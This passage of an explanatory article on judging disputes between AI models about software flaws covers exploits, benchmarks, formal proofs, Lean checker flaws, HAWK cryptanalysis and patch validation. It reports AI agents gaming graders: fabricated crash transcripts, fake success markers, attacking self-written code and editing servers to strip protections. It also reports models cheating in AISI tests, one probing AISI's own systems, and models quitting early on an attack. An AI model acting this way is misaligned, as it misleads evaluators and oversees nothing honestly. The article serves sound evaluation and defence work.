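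A test case is useful even when most reports are right, because reading the argument takes so long. QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, has also been flooded with reports. Bennée (2026), a QEMU developer, writes in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* that one account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. He says that an excellent report includes a simple test case that is easy to run. AI agents usually include a test case and a command to run it, but they often add a long analysis of the cause, which varies in quality and which somebody eventually has to read.

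One such report was nearly 4,000 words long and included a program to reproduce the problem. It concerned migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one computer to another. If someone tampers with the data in transit, the receiving copy of QEMU shuts down. Bennée found the text persuasive but couldn't tell whether the bug was critical, and expected the project would need a migration expert to decide.

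## Checking that an exploit shows what it is said to show

A bug report can describe a crash in convincing detail when no crash happened. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026) debunks an AI-written report that blamed a nonexistent function. The report also included a debugger session showing the contents of the processor's registers at the moment of the crash, but the session and the register contents were made up, and the program doesn't crash.

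A judge who tries to reproduce the crash will soon discover this. A judge who only reads the transcript may not, because the transcript is just more text from one of the debaters. AI tools can now build working reproducers, as Stenberg notes, but a PoC can run perfectly well and still prove nothing. For a demonstration to decide a dispute, all of these have to be true:

- The judge, or a program the judge trusts, runs the PoC.
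- The PoC runs against the real program, which neither debater has altered.
- Something that neither debater controls observes the effect.
- The PoC uses only the powers that the threat model gives an attacker.

In the TensorFlow Lite dispute, the accusing model could break any of these rules and still appear to win. It could fabricate a sanitizer report, crash a version of Gather that it wrote without the check, or supply a test that always prints "out-of-bounds read confirmed". It could also pass −1 straight to Gather's internal code, even if every route open to an outsider rejects negative numbers first.

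### Exploits that never reach the flaw

In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how often a PoC that looks successful has missed its target. They had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b write exploits for 20 known flaws in Java projects. A PoC passed the first test if it finished without an error and printed a success marker. The researchers told the models to have the PoC print this marker only after checking that the attack had worked. In some runs they also supplied a likely path through the code, and the PoC had to reach the end of it. They then recorded which lines each passing PoC had executed and compared these with the known location of the flaw.

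Of the 338 runs, 116 produced a PoC that passed, but only 65 of those PoCs reached the flaw. When the models had no path to follow, 58% of the passing PoCs missed the flaw, compared with 33% when the PoC had to reach the end of a path.

Some models had written their own vulnerable programs and attacked those instead of the project's code. In one case, the flaw let a malicious archive write files outside the folder where a user unpacks it. The PoC contained its own unpacking code with the same mistake and never called the project's code. Another PoC looked for a file that the attack should have created, then printed a success message even if the file wasn't there. A third did create the expected file, but through an ordinary, permitted call to the library.

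Even the 65 may include some failures, because harmless input can also reach the right lines. In Gather, for example, an index of 2 goes through the same code as an index of −1.

Similar problems arise with other kinds of software. *SmartPoC* (2025), which deals with smart contracts, warns that a model may redefine key functions of the contract it is meant to attack. *PoCGen* (2025), a system for JavaScript packages, has a rule for prototype pollution, a flaw that lets an outsider change properties shared by all of a program's objects. A PoC counts as a false positive if it changes those properties itself instead of getting the package to do it.

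### Asking for proof of a bug that isn't there

All of the flaws in *PoC-Gym* were real. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also gave agents false reports, which is closer to a dispute where the accuser may be wrong. The researchers collected 96 true and 96 false bug reports about seven large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. People had written half of each group, and a language model had written the other half. For each report, an agent had to write a PoC or say that it couldn't. The researchers then checked every PoC by hand.

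They tested two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and compared each with their own system, AnyPoC, running on the same model.

| System | True reports: valid PoC | True reports: invalid PoC | True reports: no PoC | False reports: invalid PoC | False reports: no PoC | Share of all PoCs that were valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.5) | 43 | 51 | 2 | 92 | 4 | 23% |
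| AnyPoC (Opus 4.5) | 62 | 6 | 28 | 14 | 82 | 76% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 47 | 40 | 9 | 82 | 14 | 28% |
| AnyPoC (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 61 | 2 | 33 | 4 | 92 | 91% |

The ordinary agents nearly always produced a proof of concept (PoC), whether or not the bug existed. A judge who accepted any PoC as proof would have upheld 92 of the 96 false reports given to Claude Code. About half of the PoCs for true reports were also invalid. Zhao and colleagues rejected PoCs that only imitated the program or failed for an unrelated reason. They also rejected PoCs that relied on internal functions or an unrealistic setup when normal use could trigger the bug.

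AnyPoC divides the work between several agents. One verifies the facts in the bug report, and another writes and runs the PoC. A third, the checker, then decides what should happen if the bug is real, copies the PoC into a clean environment and reruns it. The checker can't see the writer's reasoning and is instructed to trust its own run over the writer's evidence. One report alleged that a program could cause an overflow by shortening a 64-bit number to 32 bits. The checker decided that a real overflow would trigger a sanitizer error, ran the PoC in several settings, saw no such error and rejected the PoC.

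The extra checking roughly doubled the cost. Running Claude Code twice on every report cost about the same and produced a valid PoC for 56 of the true reports, but somebody would have had to find the valid ones among 366 PoCs.

The comparison favours AnyPoC somewhat, because the model-written false reports were sampled from those it had already rejected. But AnyPoC also rejected 40 and 47 of the 48 false reports written by people, so the sampling doesn't explain most of the difference. Its advantage in writing valid PoCs is less certain. For the true reports written by people, AnyPoC with GPT-5.2-Codex produced 26 valid PoCs, and Codex alone produced 24.

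The checker in AnyPoC is still a language model, and models differ in which exploits they accept. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) tested models as verifiers and found that OpenAI's o3 rejected correct exploits, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted nearly all of them. *SmartPoC* gives the model a smaller role. The model adds checks to the code, but the verdict depends on what those checks record when the exploit runs. Experts agreed with about 98% of the system's confirmations.

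### Agents that game the grader

An automatic grader can detect a real effect on the real program and still attribute it to the wrong cause. In the benchmark CVE-Bench, an agent must use a known flaw to do something specific to a server, such as making it stop responding. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in 2025 that an agent had succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of their logs from an internal version of the benchmark.

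In one example from CAISI, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data. The server stopped responding, but such a flood can overwhelm even a server that doesn't have the flaw. Several models found the same loopholes, which were concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks.

Some agents edited their copy of the server's source code to remove its protections. This never worked, because the grader monitored a separate server that the agents couldn't change.

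Partial credit can also encourage cheating. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), agents attack smart contracts on a copy of a blockchain. An early version awarded 0.3 points for any submission that compiled, so agents submitted empty contracts. The researchers now award points only for the money an exploit extracts.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses graders designed to reject exploits that only appear to work. To test whether an exploit can read memory that should be off limits, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit can return it. It repeats the test three times, with a new number and a new memory layout each time, and gives credit only if the exploit succeeds in every round. The grader receives the answers through a separate channel, so an exploit can't pass by printing a success message. The researchers' audit found 429 proofs of concept that contained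 fixed memory addresses, which the agents had guessed or copied from an earlier run, and none of them received credit.

Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable alternative. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model tested tried to cheat in some cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time. AISI believes it caught all of the attempts. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

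AISI once accidentally made a task impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. An accusing model is in much the same position when it has to demonstrate a flaw that doesn't exist.

### Comparing the vulnerable and repaired versions

Many benchmarks use the same test as *CyberGym*, in which a PoC has to trigger a failure in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one. For the TensorFlow Lite flaw, a model file with an index of −3 should produce a sanitizer report in an unpatched version but not in version 2.6.0.

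This would catch many of the misleading PoCs described above. A PoC should behave the same way with either version if it attacks its own copy of the code, always prints "success", or simply floods a server.

But a PoC can pass this comparison by triggering a different flaw from the alleged one. TensorFlow 2.6.0 contains many other changes, and any of them might have stopped the crash. Using two builds that differ only in the patch reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one patch can block several flaws. A good PoC can also fail the comparison if its input triggers the alleged flaw in the old version and an unrelated bug in the new one.

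Flaws that don't cause a crash are harder to compare. Lee and Brumley studied V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Part of V8 turns JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. Flaws in this part usually make it produce the wrong code without any illegal memory access at that moment, so sanitizers and crash comparisons miss the error.

A judge may be able to measure a different effect. Zhao and colleagues found a Firefox bug that only slowed certain operations. Their PoC timed two nearly identical loops, one of which took 165 milliseconds and the other 5.

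The comparison also requires a repaired version of the code. Benchmarks have one because they use flaws that have already been fixed, but when two models disagree about current code, the dispute is over whether there is anything to repair.

Programs often contain flaws other than the one under discussion, and a repaired version may still have them. Brumley (2026) says in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* that half of the hand-made programs in an earlier DARPA contest had vulnerabilities their authors didn't know about. In the later AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 18 unintended flaws. A PoC that crashes both the original and repaired versions may be triggering one of these other flaws, which could refute a claim that the whole program is safe.

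### From a crash to control

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a PoC that reproduces a bug doesn't necessarily show that an attacker could use the bug to cause harm. ExploitBench measures how far an agent gets from reproducing a bug towards causing harm. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, which is a demanding target because it has to run code from any website a user visits. V8 confines that code's data to an area of memory called the heap sandbox, so an attacker who corrupts data inside the sandbox still has to escape it.

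Lee and Brumley divide an attack into 16 capabilities, arranged in five tiers. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each of three models took to each stage, with the top tier split into its two parts:

| What the attacker has achieved | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 37 | 27 | 24 |
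| Gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got information about memory outside the sandbox, or access to it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program's execution | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran code of the attacker's choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The agents received a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, so finding the flawed code was easy. They had three attempts at each flaw, and the table combines the best results. For the 18 flaws where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it typically succeeded in two attempts out of three. Its total rises to 21 flaws with a second set of runs, in which the software occasionally prompted it to keep going or wrap up. GPT-5.5 succeeded on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own coding tool.

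These results are from May 2026, and newer models are probably better. LLM Stats lists a score of 0.78 for Claude Fable 5, but this may be an average over the 16 capabilities rather than the share of cases in which the model took full control.

A demonstration has to match the claim it is meant to prove. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 real flaws in the main test but never got its own code to run, so a judge who required a full exploit would have rejected all of them. A crash alone, though, is far from proof that an attacker could take over the browser. In the TensorFlow Lite case, a sanitizer report is enough to show that Gather reads forbidden memory, but to show that the flaw leaks private data, the PoC would also have to get that data back to the attacker.

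### Getting in through a different flaw

Many PoCs only trigger a flaw. In *ExploitGym*, the agent starts with an input that does this and has to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret string, or flag, from a place it can't reach legitimately. The string is newly generated, so the agent can't have memorised it.

Retrieving the flag shows that the agent got in, but not that it used the flaw in question. In tests with a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of which involved the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, 120 of which involved the intended flaw. Agents often came across a more useful flaw near the one they were studying. Occasionally, they decided that the original flaw couldn't be exploited and looked for another.

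The researchers used other models to decide which flaw an exploit had used. GPT-5.5 agreed with expert labels on all 58 exploits checked, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both of its mistakes, Claude gave credit to an exploit that used the wrong flaw. Claude was the only judge for the Mythos Preview runs, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

Those results also come from programs with some standard defences switched off. When the researchers repeated each model's successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120.

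The version of the program matters too. One V8 input in *ExploitGym* crashed only the debug build, which contains extra internal checks for developers. In the release build it produced a harmless error message, and a defender might reasonably have dismissed the report for that reason. GPT-5.4 still turned the same flaw into an exploit that ran its own code in the release build, though this no longer worked when the defences were on.

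A sanitizer also changes the program the judge is testing. It stops the program at the first memory error, which prevents an attacker from going further. *ExploitGym* therefore rebuilt its programs without sanitizers. A judge may need one build to confirm that an illegal memory access occurs and another to see what an attacker could do with it.

### Sound exploits that score nothing

Some PoCs fail only because they are in the wrong format. Test harnesses, the code that feeds inputs to the program under test, differ in the input formats they accept. According to AI Era's *CyberGym Benchmark*, MDASH's agents sometimes wrote otherwise sound reproductions in Microsoft's CyberGym tests for the fuzzing tool libFuzzer when the task used another, honggfuzz. ExploitBench reduces this risk by telling agents exactly how the grader will start the program and letting them submit without limit.

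Lee and Brumley reject some real exploits on purpose. They want exploits to be reliable, so one that works in only two of the three rounds gets no credit. To earn credit for running code, an exploit must also run it in the same thread, or line of execution, as a web page's JavaScript. One that finishes in another thread, or by launching a program already on the machine, doesn't count. *ExploitGym* accepts exploits that launch an existing program. Lee and Brumley consider its test better for counting the flaws that allow any code to run, while theirs measures how close an agent gets to a real attack on a browser.

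A powerful exploit can keep the grader from working. Penetrify, a security company, says that a successful attack in CVE-Bench may stop the processes that the grader needs to inspect. One task returned no grade in two independent runs. Penetrify hasn't measured how many successes the benchmark misses this way, but it expects the most capable agents to lose the most credit.

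## When nobody produces an exploit

A judge often has no exploit to check. The accusing model may have tried to write one and failed, or the defending model may have asked for a verdict after running thousands of tests without a failure. Either result is evidence that the code is safe, but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the accusing model tried and who chose the test inputs.

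### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a function fails on an unknown fraction p of its inputs, and someone tests it on n inputs picked independently and at random. The chance that every test passes is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.03%, the chance of passing 10,000 tests is about 5%, and it is smaller if p is higher. So if all 10,000 tests pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same bound, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

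This limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If someone runs TensorFlow Lite's unpatched Gather function on 10,000 indices from ordinary model files, it may well pass every time. The rule of three then correctly implies that Gather rarely fails on ordinary files, but that doesn't protect against an attacker who sends an index of −1.

Even a very low failure rate can leave many inputs that an attacker could use. For a single 32-bit index, 0.03% of the possible values is about 1.3 million. If only one value were dangerous, 10,000 random tests would have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of including it.

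Fuzzers usually do better than random testing. Many keep any input that reaches new code and make small changes to it, which gradually takes them deeper into the program. But each input then depends on earlier ones, so the rule of three no longer applies. A hundred million clean runs are also weak evidence about any code the fuzzer never reached.

### What a failed attack is worth

A model trying to break a program chooses its inputs as an attacker would, so its failure is better evidence that the program is secure than passing the same number of random tests. How much better depends on how often the model would find an exploitable flaw if the program had one. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the program has such a flaw. If the model would find it 90% of the time, its failure lowers the chance to about 2%. If the model would find it only 10% of the time, the chance is still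 about 18%.

The judge rarely knows this rate for the program in question. Benchmarks give a rough idea, but they consist of flaws that somebody has already found, which are probably easier to find than the ones that remain.

The rate also changes quickly from one model to the next. In Lee and Brumley's main test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Claude Mythos Preview managed to run its own code through 18 flaws, and GPT-5.5 failed to do so with any of them. A judge who took GPT-5.5's failures as evidence that the flaws couldn't give an attacker control would have been wrong about at least those 18.

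A model may also fail to find an exploit because it hasn't really tried. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes asking Mythos Preview to attack weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. In the first runs, the model reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and so don't try. After a few more prompts and several days of work, the model found an attack that Anthropic estimates is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Someone who had stopped at the first report could have mistaken it for an expert opinion that the weakened cipher was secure.

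### Proving that no input breaks the rule

A formal proof covers every input, including the ones an attacker would choose. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified programs, divides such a program into an implementation (the code itself), a specification and a proof. For Gather, the specification might be that, for every array and list of indices, the function either reports an error or reads only inside the array.

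Nobody could prove this about the unpatched function, because it's false. For a version that checks every index, the proof would cover two cases. If an index is negative or past the end of the array, the function stops with an error. Otherwise, the index points to a slot inside the array. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step, so the judge doesn't have to understand the proof or trust the model that wrote it.

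The judge must trust the proof checker. The judge must also trust that the specification expresses what people want, and that the compiler and processor translate and run the code as the proof assumes.

A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart). In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported proving its roughly 8,700 lines of C correct. Using and testing the code had uncovered 16 flaws, and work on the proof uncovered another 144. The proof took about 20 person-years, including developing tools for it.

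The original seL4 proof depended on the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code being correct. Researchers later checked the compiled program itself, so the proof no longer depended on the compiler. It still depended on the hardware, and in 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. seL4 needed a workaround on those machines, even though nobody had found a mistake in its proof.

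### Bugs around verified code

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. The proof didn't originally cover the whole compiler. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled randomly generated C programs with CompCert and several ordinary compilers, then looked for cases where the results disagreed.

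In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. A few were in CompCert, including errors in its unverified front end, which reads the C source and prepares it for the verified stages. Another problem arose because CompCert's formal description of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. But Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation stages like the optimisation errors they had found in every other compiler. After CompCert's developers fixed the reported problems, about six CPU-years of further testing found no case of it generating wrong code.

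Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree on, for example, the contents of a database. The researchers reviewed and tested three verified systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols.

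AI agents have since written verified software too, and it seems to fail in the same places. Ten agents built lean-zip, a compression library, and proved it correct in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The experimenter removed the proofs and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up, and had Claude fuzz the library with sanitizers. After nearly 106 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found one in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. That error affected every version of Lean up to that time. Claude had also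 found a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. Regehr (2026), who had worked on the 2011 compiler study, called his experience with CompCert very similar.

The clean result for lean-zip's own code doesn't show how much the proofs contributed. Lean itself prevents many memory errors, and the experiment had no unproved Lean program for comparison. The theorem about compressing and decompressing also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, but an attacker would send some other file.

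### Proofs written by AI

Proofs no longer take as much work as seL4's did. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 tools for working in Lean and lets it delegate parts of a proof to copies of itself. Each task fixes a claim about a program in advance, and EasyProver has to prove or disprove it. If it disproves the claim, the accusing side wins without an exploit.

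| Benchmark | Tasks | EasyProver | An earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERINA | 189 | 100% | 4.9% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 100% | 62.3% |
| NTP4VC | 600 | 99.5% | 3.0% |
| CLEVER | 143 | 79.0% | 54.0% |

The earlier figures count only proofs, while EasyProver's also include disproofs, though only nine on NTP4VC. The earlier systems also had different numbers of attempts, and the earlier CLEVER figure covers 161 tasks. These differences are small compared with the jump on VERINA and NTP4VC. NTP4VC is the closest of the four to practical work, since its tasks come from industrial software.

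Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test from LeetCode programming problems, also called AEGIS but unrelated to the vulnerability detector. A model solved the problems in Rust, and a tool translated the solutions into Lean. The translations keep awkward features of real programs, such as numbers that overflow when they get too large, so a proof has to show that this never happens. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 claims and proved 52.7% of them. It proved 66.7% of the claims about solutions to easy problems and 37.6% of those about solutions to hard problems.

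Nearly all the other claims remained unresolved, and Ganguly and colleagues treat these as uninformative. A claim may have no proof because it's false or because the system ran out of time. The defending model's failure to find a proof is therefore as ambiguous as the accusing model's failure to find an exploit.

Developers have also begun to use AI-written proofs outside benchmarks. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes using two commercial AI provers on production cryptographic code. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents working with almost no human help produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real codebases. In the process, the agents found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

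A count of theorems can be misleading, because a valid proof may establish very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) recreated an earlier system that has a model write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. When they tested it with Claude Opus 4.7 on simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those didn't specify what the result should be. In these cases, Dafny had checked other properties, such as that the program eventually stops.

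Only 1.9% of the accepted programs referred to a requirement defined in a separate specification. That measure is a little too strict, since a programmer can also write a good requirement next to the code. Counting requirements of any kind raises the figure to 5.3%. The earlier system's prompt hadn't asked for requirements. It gave examples of correct results, which Dafny assumes are correct during verification and checks only when the program runs.

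Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every verified program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. The most likely reason is that the specifications were too weak. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 would meet that specification, and the proof would be valid.

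The defending model would benefit from proving something easier than the claim at issue. EasyProver can't do this because a separate agent or a person first writes the statement to be proved, and the prover can't change it. Someone still has to read the statement and decide whether it rules out the alleged attack.

### Flaws in the proof checker

In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two flaws that let its checker accept proofs of false statements. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use that flaw to get any statement accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the checker, where cruder attacks were already possible.

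The second flaw was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it and listed no unusual assumptions, as Brossard (2026) notes in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*. Lean's developers released a fix three days later. In the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), they warned that the flaw could get past even Comparator, the tool that EasyProver uses and that they recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

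An independent checker called Nanoda had also accepted the false proof. Nanoda didn't have Lean's flaw, but Kumar had exploited an unrelated one in it at the same time. Using two checkers still makes cheating harder, since a false proof has to exploit a flaw in each. The Lean Language Reference describes further flaws, fixed in a later release, that Comparator would miss unless the user also ran an external checker such as Nanoda.

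All of this took deliberate effort, and an honest prover is very unlikely to stumble on such a flaw. But a model that wins a dispute by producing a proof has a reason to look for flaws like this. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AIs are so good at exploiting these bugs.

A judge can sometimes catch a false proof by asking what it depends on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an operation on text that gave one answer by Lean's logical definition and another when compiled. That was enough to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The checker was working correctly, but the proof had used an option that made it depend on Lean's compiler as well, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included this dependence.

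### Attacks that cost too much to run

Sometimes the accusing side has an attack but can't demonstrate it, because running it would take longer than the age of the Earth or more memory than exists. This is normal in cryptography. The designers of a cipher or signature scheme usually claim that every attack needs at least a certain amount of computation, more than anyone could perform, and rarely that an attack is impossible. An attack on paper that needs less computation than they claimed can refute that claim even if it is still far from practical to run.

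A recent example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme in which the owner of a secret key signs messages and anyone can verify them with a public key. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a NIST competition. In May, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced that HAWK had reached the third round after 18 months of evaluation.

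HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could recover the secret key with far less computation, but nobody knew of such a symmetry. NIST had noted that earlier methods of attack "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK, but encouraged people to keep looking.

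Mythos Preview found the symmetry used in July's published attack after about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One of its agents had rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but Universiteit Leiden (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. The attack was evidently within human reach, so the two years without one are better evidence of where people had looked than of how strong HAWK was.

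The costs below come from Anthropic and from Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. The HAWK-256 figures use a different measure of cost from the other two.

| Version | Best earlier attack | New attack | Has anyone run it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | Yes, on two keys |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | No |
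| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | No |

The new attack on HAWK-512 needs about 2¹⁰⁸ elementary operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations a second about 10 million years. Anyone who insisted on seeing a key recovered would therefore have ruled in HAWK's favour. But NIST's lowest security level requires an attack to take about as much computation as breaking AES-128, which NIST puts at 2¹⁴³ operations. The new attack needs about 34 billion times fewer, so HAWK-512 falls short of that standard.

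The case against HAWK-512 combines several kinds of evidence. Straznickas and Weis prove that an attacker can recover a key by repeatedly finding the shortest vectors in lattices of at most 257 dimensions. The designers had based their security estimate on an attack that needed 452 dimensions. The amount of computation per search is an estimate, but Straznickas and Weis use the designers' own method, which leaves out the same work, such as memory access, on both sides of the comparison.

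The attack on HAWK-256 shows that the method works in practice. It took a few hours on one large server, and HAWK's official software accepted messages signed with the recovered keys. The attack program uses some shortcuts that the proof doesn't cover, so its success doesn't confirm every step of the proof, but it makes it much less likely that the overall approach contains a basic mistake.

HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), they had confirmed the central result and said that straightforward fixes, such as doubling the scheme's parameters, would make it uncompetitive. They had more reason than anyone to find an error, so their agreement is strong evidence for the result.

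A more dramatic claim about HAWK has weaker support. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that would recover the secret key in polynomial time, so even much larger keys might not help. The algorithm depends on four unproven assumptions about numbers and may not work as described if any of them is false.

Anthropic's attack on AES also had less evidence behind it than the one on HAWK. It applies to a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and the attacker would need the encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The researchers ran the complete attack only on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For AES itself, they measured individual steps and used those measurements to calculate the total work required.

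Mythos Preview developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Neither was an expert in cryptography, which presumably slowed them down. Anthropic was much more confident in a later attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, because the researchers could choose a random key and see whether the attack recovered it.

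## Settling whether a fix works

Once the defending model concedes that the code has a flaw, it will usually offer a patch, and the two models can start disagreeing again about whether the patch works. "Works" can mean any of three things:

1. The patch blocks the exploit that the accusing model supplied.
2. The patch blocks every known route to the flaw.
3. The patch does that without changing what the program should do.

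Suppose the exploit for the TensorFlow Lite flaw is a model file that passes an index of −3 to Gather. A patch that rejects only −3 would block it, but −1 would still work. A patch that rejects every negative index in Gather would be better, but an attacker could still exploit GatherNd. A patch that refuses to open any file containing either operation would block both attacks, but it would also break every legitimate app that uses those operations.

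All three patches would pass if the judge only reran the original exploit, because that tests only the first standard. The accusing model needs a second working exploit to show that a patch leaves another route open. To show that a patch breaks something, it needs an ordinary input that the patched program now handles wrongly, and the judge has to know the correct result. The defending model would need a formal proof to rule out both kinds of input, with a specification that covers the program's normal behaviour as well as its security rules.

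### Patching the place where the program crashed

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. mruby compiles a program and then runs it on a virtual machine. The compiler sometimes failed to pack a long list of arguments into an array, and because the virtual machine expected an array, it read the wrong memory. mruby's developers corrected the compiler, whereas an AI agent added a check to the part of the virtual machine that had crashed.

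The agent's patch added a check that stopped the crash, but the compiler still made the mistake. Other parts of the virtual machine lacked the check, so a slightly different program could still make the virtual machine read outside an array. And if the first argument was an array, it passed the check, and the virtual machine used its contents as the whole list of arguments. The program then gave a wrong answer without any error.

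Agents often patch the wrong place like this. A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program failed, and the function with the mistake may not be among them. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an earlier set of 300 flaws. A patch passes if the supplied PoC no longer causes a crash, and the model passed 97.3% of the tasks. In 92 of the tasks, the developers fixed the flaw outside the functions listed in the crash report, but 64% of the model's patches for those tasks changed one of the listed functions.

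PatchBench consists of 213 tasks in which the correct fix lies outside the crash report. About a quarter of the agents' patches on SEC-bench had closely resembled the developers' published fixes, so PatchBench also moves old flaws into newer versions of the software and changes the surrounding code. It tests each patch with the original PoC and then with other crashing inputs found by fuzzing. Finally, it runs the project's own tests and some harmless inputs, and compares the results with those of a repair checked by hand. Meta's earlier patching benchmark also used fuzzing and compared behaviour (Meta, 2025).

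On PatchBench, the best three of 11 agents blocked the original PoC in over 97% of tasks. Their scores fell to between 75% and 82% with several PoCs, and to roughly half with the checks on behaviour. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, reports that no agent solved more than 59%. PatchBench contains only flaws that agents are prone to patch in the wrong place, so the drop would probably be smaller for ordinary flaws.

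### Tests from the people who fixed the bug

Developers who fix a bug often add tests of how the repaired code should behave. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests can reflect where the root cause is and how best to fix it, as well as whether the vulnerability is gone. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) uses such tests to grade AI-written patches for 112 past bugs in 84 projects. Pogorelec's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers the results.

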